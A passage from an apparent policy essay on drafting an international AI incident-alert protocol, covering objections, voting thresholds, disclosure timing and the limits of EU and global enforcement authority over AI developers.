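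| 1 December | Trial alert | Participants and countries outside the system | The secretariat runs the trial | In a report on who answered, and how fast |

Three objections show how the drafters might separate technical questions from political ones. First, a developer complains that 24 hours is too short. When the chair asks what it cannot accept, the company answers that it would have to state a cause before it knew one. The drafters change the form so that the first alert covers only what happened and which systems are at risk, which the company can accept.

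A civil society coalition then asks governments to publish every alert immediately. Security researchers reply that this would reveal weaknesses to attackers before anyone could repair them. The drafters add a provision for a public summary after 90 days, but the coalition still wants faster publication. The chair finds rough consensus, records the disagreement and explains the finding. The coalition has ten days to appeal to two outside reviewers, who can send the article back if the drafters ignored the coalition's reasons.

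The last objection comes from a government that refuses to tell a rival about failures at its own companies. Experts can estimate what the rival might learn, but they can't decide how much weight to give secrecy. The chair therefore sends ministers two versions of the protocol, one with an exemption for national security and one without. Ministers choose between them by simple majority, then vote on the whole protocol.

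If 22 governments vote yes, five vote no and three abstain, the protocol passes, because it needs 20 votes, two thirds of the 30. It binds only the 22 that voted yes, but an urgent warning should still reach hospitals in the other eight countries. Members could share the confidential technical details only with one another, which would give the eight a reason to join.

Even after a successful vote, most leading developers would be outside the protocol if the United States were among the five. Ministers could delay the protocol's start until members had authority over half of the leading developers, but that would nearly give the United States a veto. Starting with 22 seems better for an alert system, because even a partial network can warn people about attacks on hospitals. A limit on how companies train their models would need wider coverage, since developers outside it could gain a commercial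 advantage.

### What depends on legal authority

Even without any power over companies, a global forum can copy the EU's open call, appointed drafters, dated drafts and published record. It can also copy the IETF's way of testing objections. These methods require money and patient staff, and governments must agree to them early.

The EU can compel AI companies to provide information, which a UN co-chair cannot do. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

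In the alert system, national law would have to fill this gap. A government can name a duty officer by September, but its parliament might need another year to require developers to report failures. Until then, the officer would depend on voluntary reports, and a company could stay silent about its worst failures. Enforcing the law also takes staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

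If talks on the code had failed, the Commission could have imposed rules, but no global AI forum has that power. The thirty governments could partly make up for this by agreeing in January that, if the vote fails, the proposal's supporters will adopt the draft among themselves on 1 July instead of letting it lapse. Opponents could stay out, but they could no longer keep the status quo for everyone by waiting.

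Some governments are already acting without American support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States cannot stop them from creating such a body. But its inspectors would need the developer's consent to examine a model in an American laboratory, unless an American law required access or a member country's law made access a condition of selling the model there.
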